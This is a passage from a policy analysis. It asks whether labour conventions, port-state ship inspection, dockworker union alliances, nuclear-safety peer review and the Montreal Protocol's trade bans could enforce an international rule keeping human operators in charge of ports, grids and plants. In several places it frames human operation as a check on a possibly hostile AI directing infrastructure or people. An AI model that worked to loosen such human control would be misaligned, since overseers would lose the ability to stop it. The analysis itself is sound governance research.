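In June 2026 the ILO took up automation again, this time software that manages workers. On 12 June the conference adopted Convention No. 193, on people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and data labellers. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and Britain abstained. Delegates ran out of time to finish the non-binding guidance meant to accompany the convention.

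States that ratify must make platforms tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them, evaluate them or generate decisions about their work. If such a decision seriously harms a worker, the worker can ask for a written explanation. For the worst outcomes, such as withheld pay or a suspended account, the worker can also ask for a review with "appropriate human involvement". A delivery rider whose account an algorithm closes could make the company have a person reconsider the decision.

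These duties apply only to platforms, though conventional employers use similar software. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* cites a 2025 survey in which 90% of American managers worked in firms using at least one tool of this kind, and suggests that the convention could serve as a model for other workplaces. Workers there might then find it easier to question a strange instruction from software, which would slightly reduce the danger of an AI directing people who don't know what they are helping. But the review happens after the decision and only at the worker's request, so it would not provide a check on crane software at a port that had already replaced its operators.

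### Why the seafarers' convention has more force

The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 merged more than thirty older ILO treaties into one. It sets minimum standards for seafarers' pay, contracts, rest, food, cabins and medical care, and leaves crew size to the flag state. The dock work convention needed only two ratifications to take effect, but this one needed 30, from states with at least a third of the world's merchant tonnage. This minimum participation clause delayed it until August 2013. More than 100 states have now ratified it, and their ships make up over 90% of the world's tonnage.

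A ship of 500 gross tonnage or more that sails internationally must carry a maritime labour certificate from its flag state, valid for up to five years. Inspectors in other member states' ports normally accept the certificate as evidence that the ship complies. They can inspect the ship in more detail if the papers are missing or false, if they see clear signs of poor conditions, if the owner seems to have changed flags to escape the rules, or if someone complains.

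Member states must also treat ships from countries outside the convention no more favourably than ships from countries inside it. Ships from outside countries therefore face the same standards in port, and they have no certificate to shorten the inspection. Without this rule, a registry could stay out of the convention and offer owners cheaper crews. The United States has never ratified the convention, but its Coast Guard offers American ships voluntary inspections and a statement of compliance to show to foreign officials.

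This probably helps explain why the big registries joined early. A registry that stayed out risked losing shipowners to other flags. Liberia was the first state to ratify, and the Marshall Islands and Panama had followed by 2009.

### One ship, from complaint to detention

Suppose a bulk carrier with 20 crew docks at Port A, whose government has ratified the convention. The owner hasn't paid the crew for two months and owes them $80,000. One of the sailors complains to the port authority, which must keep the sailor's name confidential. A union, or anyone else with an interest in the crew's safety and health, could also have complained.

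The ship's certificate is in order, and the inspection might have ended there without the complaint. Because of it, an inspector compares the contracts with the wage accounts, asks several sailors in private how much money reached their families, and finds that wages have not been paid. For a minor fault, the inspector would give the master a deadline and let the ship go. But unpaid wages can be a serious breach, and a ship with a serious or repeated breach must stay in port until the owner corrects it or the authority accepts a plan for doing so. Port A detains the ship and informs the flag state.

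If the ship earns $16,000 a day, five days at the quay cost the owner $80,000, as much as the overdue wages, and the wages are still due. The owner pays the wages and the ship sails. Port A shares the inspection result with neighbouring countries, whose inspectors will examine the ship more closely next time, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban from the region's ports. If Port A had detained the ship without good reason, the owner could have claimed compensation, which gives inspectors a reason to be careful.

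A port state can inspect a foreign ship without a vote at the International Labour Organization (ILO) or the flag state's consent. By contrast, after a commission of inquiry on Belarus, the ILO sent reminders for 19 years before it invoked Article 33 of its constitution.

### How well inspection works

European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum. In 2024 inspectors detained the ship in about 4% of these inspections, mostly for problems such as faulty fire equipment. But in the first year after the Maritime Labour Convention took effect, 113 of the group's 649 detentions involved breaches of it.

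Critics complain that the outcome depends too much on the port. There are nine regional agreements like the Paris one, and the United States runs its own system. These systems differ in how many ships they inspect and how readily they detain them, and some ports have few trained inspectors or have officials who expect gifts. The owner of a substandard ship can plan its voyages to avoid strict ports, which is a form of leakage, like changing the ship's registry. Many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned oil rarely visit a port with strict inspectors.

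Labour conditions are also harder to inspect than equipment such as lifeboats. In 2020 researchers at the World Maritime University reported that crews commonly adjusted their records of working hours so that the ship appeared to comply. Sailors went along because they feared for their jobs, and inspectors seldom had time to prove the records false. A rule on human operators could fail in the same way if inspectors only checked the duty roster.

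Port inspectors could do better with a practical test. They already ask crews to run fire and lifeboat drills. They could also ask an officer to switch off the automatic navigation and steer by hand, or ask a remote operations centre to take control of its ship while they watched from the bridge. This would show whether anybody could take over that day, though not whether anybody was paying attention at sea.

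The Maritime Labour Convention itself can't provide that test. It protects people who work on board a ship, for example by requiring decent cabins, but it doesn't require the ship to have a crew, so it protects no one if the owner removes everyone.

### Which infrastructure travels?

Like ships, aircraft have to enter places where their own governments have no authority, and European officials already carry out spot checks on foreign airliners between flights. Lorries and trains also cross borders, but they can serve the domestic market instead, which a ship built for ocean trade can't easily do.

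Other countries can't inspect Port B's cranes in their own ports, but they can set conditions on the ships those cranes load. The United States already does this for port security. Its Coast Guard visits foreign ports to judge how well they guard against terrorism. If a country's ports fall short, ships that have called there recently must take extra precautions, such as posting guards, before they may enter an American port. A group of countries could treat automated ports the same way, with delays or extra inspections for any ship that had used one. In the two-port example, this would achieve little if Port A acted alone, because a ship that unloads at B has no need to visit A. It would matter once most of the ship's other destinations had joined.

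Electricity crosses borders with nothing for an inspector to examine, but a country can still make a grid connection depend on how its neighbour runs its grid. European grid operators set technical conditions for Ukraine to join their network, but connected it early, in March 2022, after Russia invaded. Cutting a connection usually hurts both sides, and an island grid has no connection to cut. Countries where undersea data cables come ashore can attach conditions to the landing licence, but the people or software managing the traffic may be on another continent.

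Waterworks, dams and most power stations offer a foreign government no such opening.

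## Dockworker and transport unions acting across borders

Dockworkers can refuse to unload a foreign ship without the legal grounds a government would need to detain it. In November 2025 dockworkers' unions from dozens of countries promised to act together against companies that automate ports. If the unions kept that promise, they could put pressure on countries that are not bound by any treaty.

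Dockworker and transport unions have leverage across borders because container shipping is concentrated. Most containers pass through a limited number of large ports, and a ship that can't unload in one has to wait or sail to another. A few companies run most of the ships, and some, such as the Mediterranean Shipping Company (MSC), also run terminals. A company that automates a terminal in one country may therefore depend on dockworkers in many others.

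Suppose a shipping company automates a terminal it owns, saving $10 on each of a million containers a year. Dockworkers' unions in other countries respond by refusing to unload 40 of its ships for three weeks. If an idle ship costs $50,000 a day, the company loses $42 million, more than four years of savings. The unions can therefore put pressure on the company even though their own governments have no authority over the terminal.

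Unions have a free-rider problem too. A port that accepts a diverted ship earns extra fees, and its dockworkers may earn overtime. In February 2025 a Dutch union asked dockworkers around Europe to refuse ships diverted from a strike in Rotterdam, but Knowler (2025), in *Rallying cry*, found no reports of any port refusing them. Dockworkers do sometimes act in solidarity. In 1997 those in Oakland, Vancouver and Japan refused to unload the *Neptune Jade* in support of dockers sacked in Liverpool, though the Liverpool dockers still lost their dispute.

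A small group of workers can disrupt a port if other workers respect its picket line. According to The Maritime Executive's *ILWU Watchmen May Strike at LA/Long Beach*, a strike threatened by security guards in autumn 2026 could have affected half of the Los Angeles-Long Beach port complex. Schuler (2026) reports in *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike Deadline Nears* that more than 110 trade associations urged the two sides to settle. Los Angeles and Long Beach already have automated terminals, so automation doesn't necessarily end this kind of leverage.

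### The campaign against flags of convenience

The ITF, the transport workers' federation that joined the pilots' campaign, has used the same leverage since 1948 against flags of convenience. Shipowners use these flags when they register ships in countries they have little connection to, often to hire cheaper crews. The federation wanted the ships registered in their owners' own countries and, until then, higher pay for their crews. It failed at the first aim, since most of the world's tonnage now sails under a foreign flag. Portside reports that the federation's delegates have pledged to continue the campaign.

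It did much better on pay. The federation sets minimum terms and gives a certificate to ships whose owners sign an agreement that meets them. Its inspectors, more than a hundred union officials in ports around the world, board ships and compare the crew's contracts with what the owner has paid. They can ask dockworkers or tug crews not to serve a ship until the owner signs or pays, though they can't detain it as a government inspector can. This works best in countries where such boycotts are legal.

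The unions organised a four-day international boycott in 1958. Since 2003 they have negotiated pay on thousands of ships with an international group of employers, and the result may be the closest thing any industry has to a global wage agreement. It also reserves some cargo work, such as securing containers, for dockworkers where they are available, so dockworkers stood to gain jobs by helping sailors.

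Shipowners often found it cheaper to sign an agreement than to resist. If an agreement adds $300 a month to the pay of each of the 20 sailors on the bulk carrier in the earlier example, it costs the owner $72,000 a year, less than the owner loses when the ship sits idle for five days. The owner of an automated terminal is harder to pressure because it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars and can't easily reverse the decision, so dockworkers would need to act before the company buys the machines.

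### What the American contract allows

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, went on strike on 1 October 2024. Its president, Harold Daggett, demanded "absolute airtight language that there will be no automation or semi-automation" (Brice 2024, *The dockworkers’ strike ends for now*). The union suspended the strike after three days, once it had agreed on wages with the employers. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reports a raise of 62% over six years.

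Automation took longer to settle. Fortune (2024) reported that Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the union in December, writing that the money saved was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" to workers. The parties signed their settlement in March 2025, and the contract runs until 30 September 2030.

In *Global Union Dockworkers Sign Historic “Lisbon Summit Resolution” That Creates World-Wide Alliance* (2025), the International Longshoremen's Association says its contract protects its members "against any forms of automation", but the contract text published by the employers' alliance USMX is narrower.

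| Equipment | Status until September 2030 |
|---|---|
| Terminals and container-handling machines "devoid of human interaction" | Banned |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Banned |
| New remotely operated yard cranes | Allowed, if an operator controls the movement of cargo to and from ships and lorries |
| Rail-mounted yard cranes already in use | Allowed, with their present staffing |
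| Other new technology | Allowed after agreement on staffing, or after arbitration |

"Devoid of human interaction" is a low standard, because a terminal where one person approved the software's moves might pass it. The rule for new yard cranes is much stricter, requiring at least one operator per machine whenever the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time. When it is serving only ships, local negotiators decide the number of operators. The MASS Code for autonomous ships sets no comparable ratio, so on this point an American labour contract goes further than the international code.

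An employer must notify the union before buying new technology. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days, and the dispute must then go to arbitration within another 30. The arbitrator rules within 30 days of the end of the hearing, and the ruling is binding. The union can therefore delay a machine for seven months or more, but it has no general veto. Chirls, in *Longshore unions to unite for ‘anti-automation’ protest*, says the contract "permits some port automation". *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, published by the union-sympathetic Labor Notes, describes the main gain as guaranteed jobs where employers automate partially.

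The union can ask for an independent audit, and a terminal that has broken the rules must pay $10,000 a day into a fund for dockworkers. That is $3.65 million a year, so a terminal that saved $125,000 on each of 30 posts could pay it and still save money. But the union can also withhold labour from a terminal that refuses to acknowledge a violation, or from an employer that ignores a final ruling. It can refuse to work the ships of any carrier that hasn't signed the contract, much as members of a trade club penalise outsiders.

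### The Lisbon alliance

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) took its campaign abroad in November 2025, when it held a two-day conference in Lisbon with the International Dockworkers Council, a federation of unions from 41 countries. Hundreds of delegates came from more than 60 countries, according to the Maritime Union of New Zealand's *Powerful Global Alliance aims to Halt Job-Killing Port Automation* (2025). The ILA counted about a thousand. In its publicity, the ILA lists leaders of the American West Coast dockworkers, the Australian and Portuguese unions, and two American unions of ships' officers among those present.

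The delegates unanimously adopted a resolution creating a Global Maritime Alliance. The Maritime Executive's *Unions Form Global Alliance to Oppose Port Automation* (2025) reports that the delegates promised to fight any automation that cost jobs or violated workers' rights. If a port automated without consulting unions and getting their consent, dockworkers would stop work together.

Harold J. Daggett, president of the International Longshoremen's Association, threatened "a global three-to-four-week strike" against any company that brought "job-killing automation" to a member port, according to the union's *ILA President Harold J. Daggett Opens Anti-Automation Conference In Lisbon* (2025). He described the strikes as "selective", meaning they would target the companies that defied the unions. This would make the threat easier to carry out than closing whole ports, because dockworkers could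 keep earning wages from other companies' ships.

A year later the alliance appears not to have carried out the threat. On 30 October 2026 the International Longshoremen's Association announced that its leaders had held what it called a historic meeting with MSC in Geneva. On the same day dockworkers in 113 ports in 22 countries struck over a different issue, arms shipments and the deaths of seafarers in wars. MarineLink's *Dockworkers Strike Continues Friday Against Arms Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes campaigners' prediction that the protest would halt 52,000 containers, which Reuters could not verify. At Piraeus, Greece's largest port, dockworkers planned to stop for only three hours, according to MarineLink's *Dockworkers Strike Against Arms Shipments at More Than 100 Ports Globally* (2026). The strike shows that unions can coordinate across borders for a day over wars that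 are killing their colleagues, but persuading members to refuse a company's ships for three weeks because of cranes in another country is much harder.

The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) is not among the organisations the ILA named at Lisbon, although its Australian affiliate attended. It is the larger of the two international federations that represent dockworkers, and it has generally been more willing to bargain. Its then president said in the federation's *Conference sets port automation agenda* that automation "will not be imposed, it will come through negotiation". The two federations agreed in 2016 to work more closely together (PortNews, *ITF and IDC ink statement of intent*, 2016), but they remain separate.

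No Chinese union was on the ILA's list either. China has some of the world's largest automated terminals, including those in Shanghai and Qingdao. Its only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party, so foreign unions can't expect workers there to join a strike. Foreign unions could refuse ships loaded at the automated terminals, but so much container trade starts in China that they would be refusing a large share of their own work.

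### Bans on sympathy strikes

American law generally forbids unions from pressuring one company over a dispute with another. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) refused to handle Soviet cargo, and in 1982 the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal. In the 1990s the ILA asked Japanese dockworkers to refuse Florida fruit that non-union workers had loaded. An American appeals court found that the ILA wasn't liable, because the Japanese unions had acted independently. The ILA can therefore sometimes ask foreign unions for help, but American law might prevent it from helping them in return.

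It has also promised not to strike during its present contract, with exceptions listed in the text. Its members may refuse to cross a genuine picket line, but that doesn't clearly give them the right to join a worldwide strike over a terminal in Asia. The union that leads the alliance may therefore be one of the least able to act before October 2030.

Britain has banned sympathy strikes since 1990. The rules vary elsewhere in Europe, but European Union law adds another obstacle. In 2003 the Finnish ferry company Viking Line wanted to move a ship to the Estonian flag and pay Estonian wages, and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) asked its member unions not to negotiate with the company. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that unions could restrict a company's freedom to move only if jobs or working conditions were under serious threat and the action was proportionate.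 A boycott to save particular jobs might pass that test, but if a port had guaranteed everyone's job, a boycott meant to keep AI dependent on people would be harder to defend.

### Do automated ports work better?

The unions argue that ports gain little from automation. Harold Daggett's son Dennis, who helps lead both organisations behind the Lisbon conference, said that "fully automated" terminals perform poorly and need manual intervention every day (International Longshoremen's Association, *With Global Maritime Alliance Success Achieved In Lisbon, Portugal, Harold J. Daggett*, 2025). If these terminals do need daily intervention, they depend on people even without a rule requiring human workers.

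Independent evidence supports part of this. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental transport policy body, concluded in 2021 that automation was no "magic wand" for efficiency, especially in ports where large ships cause sharp peaks in work, according to inforMARE's *Port automation?* (2021). The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2018 that operating costs at automated ports fell by 15% to 35%, but productivity also fell, by 7% to 15%.

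A port can still save money with slower machines. Suppose a terminal spends $100 million a year to handle a million containers, or $100 each. If automation cuts its operating costs by 25% and the number of containers it handles by 10%, each container costs about $83. The terminal then saves roughly $15 million a year on the containers it still handles, so automation saves money overall if the machines cost less than that a year.

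Employers also argue that they need automation to grow. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) points out that most American ports have no new land, so they can handle more cargo only by stacking containers more densely. Knowler reports that a port executive at Antwerp-Bruges said automation would help with a shortage of workers and keep the port competitive.

Estimates of automation's effect on jobs depend on the comparison used. A 2022 Economic Roundtable study for the West Coast dockworkers' union estimated that two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. A study for the employers that year found that paid hours at the same terminals had grown faster than at the ports' other terminals. Both findings could be right. If automation halves the work per container and the terminal handles twice as many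 containers, hours stay the same, but there are half as many jobs as there would have been without automation.

Strikes are also expensive, and the same power that might let dockworkers cut off a hostile AI's supplies lets them cut off everyone else's. Spencer (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned that the alliance could paralyse the world economy. He cited an estimate that a one-week strike at the ILA's ports would cost nearly $4 billion. In 2024, J.P. Morgan analysts had estimated about that much per day, though they expected the economy to recover some of it later. Daggett himself has publicly described shops closing and construction workers losing their jobs by the third week of a strike.

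### Jobs or human control

Unions oppose automation mainly because it eliminates jobs, so an employer with enough money can often buy their consent. In 1960 the West Coast union let employers bring in labour-saving machines in return for retirement and other benefits. Its current contract accepts "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals", according to PMA, the employers' association there. S&P Global reported that in 2023 the union negotiated over how many mechanics would work at automated terminals. Even Daggett told other union leaders in 2012 that job security, including retraining for maintenance work, was central to any deal on automation, according to Maritime Professional's *Labor Union Summit Focuses on Automation Issue* (2012). Like the dock work convention, these bargains can protect workers while a port automates its cranes.

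The Antwerp executive complained about agreements that keep eight people on a job after automation has reduced the work to four, leaving the other four paid to sit in a corner. Those four could be useful for a human-operation rule if they still practised moving containers by hand, but a union that cares only about pay has no particular reason to insist that they do.

A union's case also weakens if the machines improve. Daggett seems aware of this, since he urged members in the International Longshoremen's Association's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026) to move more containers per hour to counter the threat of automation. That is sensible advice for keeping jobs, but it accepts a competition over speed that the dockworkers could lose.

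Unions could strengthen a human-operation rule by helping to check compliance. A crane operator knows whether the controls still work and whether the software is making the decisions. A convention could extend seafarers' right to complain to crane operators and their unions.

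## Nuclear safety by peer review

Governments can enforce shipping rules by detaining foreign ships in port, but they have no similar way to enforce rules on foreign power stations. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, the main treaty on nuclear power plants, relies instead on peer review, which takes place about every three years and carries no penalties. The convention requires plants to have enough qualified staff, so it is probably the closest thing to an international rule that people must operate power stations.

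### Why governments chose general duties

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe, but governments were still unwilling to give up control of nuclear safety. That September, France's delegate told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that states could neither share nor delegate the power to regulate nuclear safety. American and British officials took a similar position.

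Work on a treaty began in 1991, and experts from about 50 countries met seven times to draft it. Jankowitsch and Flakus, in *International convention on nuclear safety*, report an early preference for general principles over technical details. Germany's environment minister had proposed adding technical protocols that governments could update regularly, but the negotiators rejected the idea. The legal scholar Michel Montjoie, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 96* (2015), gives several reasons for avoiding detail, including that national rules were hard to harmonise and that precise international rules might have weakened the principle that a plant's operator is primarily responsible for its safety.

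Strict standards might also have kept out the countries with older Soviet-designed reactors, whose plants caused the most concern. The State Department explained, in a text printed in the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), that countries could join first and improve over time, with regular reviews to encourage them. The department also assured senators that the United States could comply without new legislation.

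The convention had a minimum participation clause: it needed 22 ratifications to take effect, including 17 from states that had started up a power reactor, so countries without nuclear plants could not launch it among themselves. It took effect in 1996, and Iran is now the only state with operating nuclear power plants that has not joined. Barrett's models would predict such wide membership for a treaty that requires little beyond what its members would do anyway.

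### What Articles 11 and 12 require

Article 11 of the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each state to take "appropriate steps" to ensure that "sufficient numbers of qualified staff" are available for all safety-related work at each plant throughout its life. Article 12 requires states to take account of the "capabilities and limitations of human performance".

Neither article specifies how many staff are needed or where they must be. If a control room has eight people on each shift and the owner installs software that lets three do the work, the government can report that three are now sufficient. Article 12 doesn't clearly prevent this either. A regulator could cite it as a reason to keep operators in practice, because people who rarely intervene are slow to take over. But an owner could cite human fatigue and error as reasons to give more work to software.

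The convention covers only civil plants on land, so it leaves out naval reactors and floating power stations. In 2026 the parties agreed to consider how to discuss which new types of reactor it should cover. The choice of reactors could affect staffing, since some developers of very small reactors hope to run them remotely.

### One review, from report to summary

For the latest review, France's nuclear regulator, ASNR, first wrote a national report, due by 1 September 2025, on how the country meets its duties. Governments have a lot of freedom over what they put in these reports. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), for instance, includes a section by the nuclear industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

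French officials then read other countries' reports and sent questions and comments to more than 80 countries. France received over 240 questions in return, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The regulator and the French plant operators had until 16 March 2026 to answer.

Governments met in Vienna from 13 to 24 April. In the first week they split into seven country groups, each including states with nuclear programmes of different sizes and states with none. France presented its report to its group and answered more questions. The group credited France with one "good practice", a plan to meet the nuclear industry's future need for skilled workers. It also noted nine areas of good performance and two issues for France to deal with. Each group must agree on its review of each country by consensus.

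In the second week the parties negotiated a public summary report, also by consensus. The debates are confidential. No independent experts judge the national reports, whereas the ILO has a committee of jurists that judges reports on labour conventions. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) gives the following figures.

| Participation in the 2026 review | Number |
|---|---|
| Parties to the convention | 98 |
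| Parties that attended | 87 |
| Parties that submitted no national report | 13 |
| Parties that submitted a report late | 11 |
| Parties that asked no written questions | 33 |
| Written questions in all | 5,481 |
| Questions that received no answer | 79 |

None of the 13 parties that submitted no report has a nuclear power plant, so the missing reports matter less than they might seem to. But China reported late, and Mexico, which runs two reactors, asked no written questions. Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, didn't answer the questions it received. Participation has still improved since 2014. According to Montjoie, 40% of parties missed the deadline for reports that year and 40% asked no questions. In 2026, about 24% missed the deadline and about 34% asked no questions.

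### The passage on artificial intelligence

The 2026 summary report lists AI among the issues that came up in several country groups. It says responsibility for safety should stay with the organisations that operate the plants, "with human oversight and competence essential for adequate validation and verification".

This isn't binding, because a summary report records what governments discussed and can't add duties to the convention. The meeting's president only recommended that governments describe their situation, where applicable, in their reports for the next meeting, in April 2029. A binding version would require an amendment, which would take effect only after 74 parties, three-quarters of the current total, had ratified it. It would then apply only to the parties that had ratified it.

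Even if this sentence were binding, it would require people to check that an AI system works, which is a different job from running the plant. Like much of the language on human oversight in international AI agreements, it doesn't specify what those people must be able to do.

### Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear power station in Europe, in March 2022. In its national report for the 2026 meeting, Russia claimed that the plant was now under its jurisdiction. Every European Union member except Hungary condemned the claim in a joint statement, the EEAS's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which 11 other countries supported. The statement lists ten articles that Russia was preventing Ukraine from fulfilling, including the duties on staffing and human performance. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argued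 that only Ukraine could report on the plant and asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting.

The summary report doesn't reject it. The text needed consensus, so both Russia and Ukraine had to accept it. It says that an unnamed party could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed with the reporting on Zaporizhzhia, and refers readers to a separate report by the president. The European Union and its allies welcomed even this mention. Governments couldn't agree to name the country whose army occupies a nuclear plant, so they are unlikely to name a country for cutting night shifts at its own plants.

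### The Swiss proposal

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. Switzerland responded in December 2013 by proposing an amendment to the convention. Countries would have to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. A second sentence added the expensive part, that these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants". More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*.

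In spring 2014 two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. Diplomats told Nasralla (2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*) that the United States and Russia opposed it. Some opponents said ratification would take too long, and critics pointed out that the American industry had already spent billions of dollars on improvements since Fukushima. Some diplomats also feared that a more punishing treaty would put off countries already reluctant to take full part in peer review. One diplomat said that for opponents the proposal was "a matter of national sovereignty" (elEconomista, *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step*).

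Switzerland might have won a vote, since adopting an amendment takes two-thirds of the parties and most parties in 2015 had no reactors to upgrade. But the amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it. ENSI, the Swiss regulator, explains in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* that without the consent of countries such as the United States, China and India, many reactors would have remained exempt. The supporters were mostly countries that had no nuclear plants or already had similar rules.

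Switzerland therefore accepted a compromise, and on 9 February 2015 all the parties present adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. The text, in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), keeps the main Swiss aims. It calls for "reasonably practicable or achievable safety improvements" to existing plants, made "in a timely manner". But its principles are not legally binding and guide governments only "as appropriate". Governments promised to cover the principles in later national reports, and in their 2026 reports they confirmed that they were following them.

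The European Union had already made similar aims binding on its members through a directive in July 2014. The directive also requires only reasonably practicable improvements to older plants, so it differs mainly in how it is enforced. Member states had to write it into national law, and the European Commission can take a state that fails to do so to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. The directive also requires peer reviews on particular safety topics at least every six years. The EU therefore combines peer review with legal enforcement, but it already had a commission and a court to enforce its laws, and the wider group of nuclear states has neither.

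### Does peer review change behaviour?

The IAEA argues in its overview, *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, that the reviews improve safety because writing a report makes a government assess itself, and the meetings spread good practices and draw attention to problems. This explains how the reviews might work, but it doesn't measure whether they have. Plants became safer after Fukushima, but it is hard to say how much the convention contributed. Rafael Grossi, who chaired the 2015 conference and later became head of the IAEA, told delegates that operators and national regulators had begun making changes without delay.

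Peer review failed worst in Japan. The convention requires governments to keep nuclear regulators effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, yet the parties at the 2005 review concluded that every state present was complying. Montjoie writes that other governments knew the Japanese authorities had weaknesses but mentioned them only in private.

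Defenders of the system argue that governments will be frank only if it does them no harm. A government that admits to a shortage of trained operators can get advice from others with the same problem. If the admission could lead to a penalty, its lawyers would probably remove it from the report. Defenders add that a country has its own reasons to prevent nuclear accidents, since much of the damage would be at home. This resembles the version of the ten-state example in which human operators mainly protect the state that keeps them.

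The argument is plausible, but Japan's case suggests that removing penalties isn't enough to make governments frank about one another. Each government that might have criticised Japan would soon be under review itself. Montjoie also points out that treaties have options between punishment and inaction. Many environmental agreements begin with technical help or money, move on to formal recommendations, and use penalties only if those fail. The richer nuclear states didn't want even the first of these steps in the convention, because they feared they would have to pay for other countries' safety.

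Peer review has worked better in at least one case where the reviewers were not governments. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which plant operators founded in 1989, sends teams to inspect its members' plants. According to Montjoie, one team found that staff at a new Indian plant had too little training, and the association made the operator delay the start-up. This is good evidence that peers can enforce a staffing standard. The association's reviews had also found breaches of safety rules at TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima Daiichi, but those findings did not lead to the necessary changes.

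### Staffing rules that save money when broken

At the 2026 meeting, governments were worried about having too few nuclear workers, and they discussed ageing staff, recruitment and how to pass on experience. Peer review suits this problem because a government that wants more operators has good reason to describe its shortage and ask how others have dealt with theirs. But a government that wants fewer operators has a reason to hide what it is doing.

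Suppose a convention requires four operators on duty in every grid control room, and a country keeps only one. If each room needs five crews to cover the week, the country saves 15 salaries per room. At $100,000 a salary, it saves $60 million a year across 40 control rooms, or $180 million over the three years between reviews. Other countries may ask an awkward question about this at the next review, but it can answer that its staffing is sufficient.

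A company that understaffs a nuclear plant puts its own reactor at risk. If a country cuts staff despite a rule meant to keep AI dependent on people, it keeps all the savings, but much of the added danger falls on other countries. Peer review alone would therefore do little to prevent such cuts.

Peer review could do more if most states wanted to comply but doubted that the others would. In the version of the ten-state example where safety requires all ten to keep their operators, each state had to be about 89% sure that each of the others would keep theirs. A government's report on itself won't provide that much confidence, but a visit might if the reviewers could arrive at short notice, talk to operators in private and ask them to run the grid without the software for an hour. The convention would also need to replace "sufficient" with a number, so that reviewers could tell when a control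 room fell short. It could then penalise governments for false reports but not for shortages they admitted, which would preserve some of the frankness that defenders of peer review want.

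## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 bars its members from trading certain chemicals with countries that stay outside, the kind of penalty that governments kept out of the nuclear safety convention. Every country has since joined, and the treaty has ended almost all use of the chemicals that did most harm to the ozone layer, so people who propose trade clubs often take it as their model. But a club meant to keep human operators in place would need something like a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which the protocol's members considered and never adopted.

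The ozone layer lies 10 to 50 kilometres above the ground and absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic and very stable, and manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards. Their stability lets them drift intact up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a country that kept using them would still benefit from other countries' cuts.

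### Limits that members could tighten

The original treaty required members to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze those of three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Its minimum participation clause required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, so a group of small users could not have brought it into force. It took effect in January 1989.

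The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFCs, imported none and sold 30 tonnes to an outsider could at first report consumption of 70 tonnes. From 1993, sales to outsiders no longer counted as exports, so the same country would have to report 100 tonnes. As the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains, this gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join.

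Members can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers through an "adjustment", which binds all of them six months later without national ratification. The rules allow a majority vote, but in practice members decide by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1992 members used an adjustment to stop CFC production in rich countries by the end of 1995, apart from a few essential uses and supplies for developing countries. A treaty on human operators could use the same method to change, for example, the number of cranes one person may supervise, without waiting years for parliaments to approve each change.

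### What Article 4 banned

Under Article 4, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from outsiders by January 1990, and a later amendment banned exports to outsiders from 1993. Members also drew up a list of goods that contain the chemicals, including refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols, fire extinguishers and insulation boards. The list took effect in May 1992, and members that hadn't objected to it had a year to ban imports of those goods from outsiders. Members never made similar lists for chemicals they added to the protocol later, because those chemicals were due to be phased out before the bans could start.

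Members also agreed to discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals to countries outside the protocol, and to stop offering new subsidies or export credits for those exports. The equivalent for a human-operation rule would be to restrict sales of fully automated cranes or grid software to countries outside the club. That would only work if the countries with the main suppliers were members. For cranes, these would have to include China, because a Chinese company, ZPMC, makes most of the world's large quay cranes.

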